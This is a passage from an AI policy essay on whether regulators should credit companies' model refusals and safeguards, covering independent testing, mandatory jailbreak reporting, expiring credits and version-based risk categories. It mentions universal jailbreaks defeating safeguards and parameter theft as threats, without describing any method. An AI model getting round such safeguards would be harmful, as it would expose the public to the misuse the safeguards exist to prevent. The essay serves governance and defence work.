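Giving credit for refusals only when setting a company's duties, and not when assigning the model's risk category, is the safest choice because a mistaken estimate does the least damage. A company that wrongly believes its refusals work still has to test them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, takes a similar approach. Federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the United States already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Federal examiners inside the companies would check whether the safeguards match each model's risk.

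The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar arrangement in companies' own frameworks, where reaching a capability threshold triggers extra safeguards. A law could still reward good results within the category, for example by letting a company with strong safeguards report less often or offer a model to more customers.

Conditional credit would give companies a larger reward, but the conditions would have to be strict. Independent testers should attack the whole product, including its classifiers and account controls. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) has called for independent experts from several disciplines to help manage misuse risk. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of known attacks that a leading model should withstand, could be an entry test, but more testing would be needed because FAR.AI says that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure.

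The credit would also need an expiry date. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking safeguards over time. Yearly renewal would probably be too slow by itself, because in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk passed the limit within three months of a universal jailbreak. The company would therefore also have to report serious jailbreaks immediately. The regulator could suspend the credit if an independent assessor rated a jailbreak "high" or "critical", or if the company loosened its classifiers or gave the model new tools.

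Under all these conditions, the company would still have to test the model, report problems and protect the parameters. It would save little besides paperwork, so conditional credit may be hardly more attractive than credit in the duties. If a legislature dropped the conditions to make the reward larger, the original objection would apply again.

Separate categories for versions with different safeguards would match what customers receive. A law could put Fable 5 in a lower category than Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, even though the European Commission's guidelines treat such versions as one model. The regulator could then concentrate on who gets Mythos 5. But a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 can give a member of the public much of what Mythos 5 offers, and anyone who steals the parameters of one version has the other too.

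A model could also have thousands of versions. CDT (2024) pointed out that a model developer's risk assessments and guardrails may not carry over to the applications that others build. If an application developer connects a model with guardrails to new tools, the original test results may no longer apply, and the regulator would need a separate assessment. Version-based categories therefore suit rules about finished products better than rules about models. A regulator could keep one category for the model itself, with the same testing and security duties for every version, and use the version only to decide which customers may have access and what checks they must pass first.
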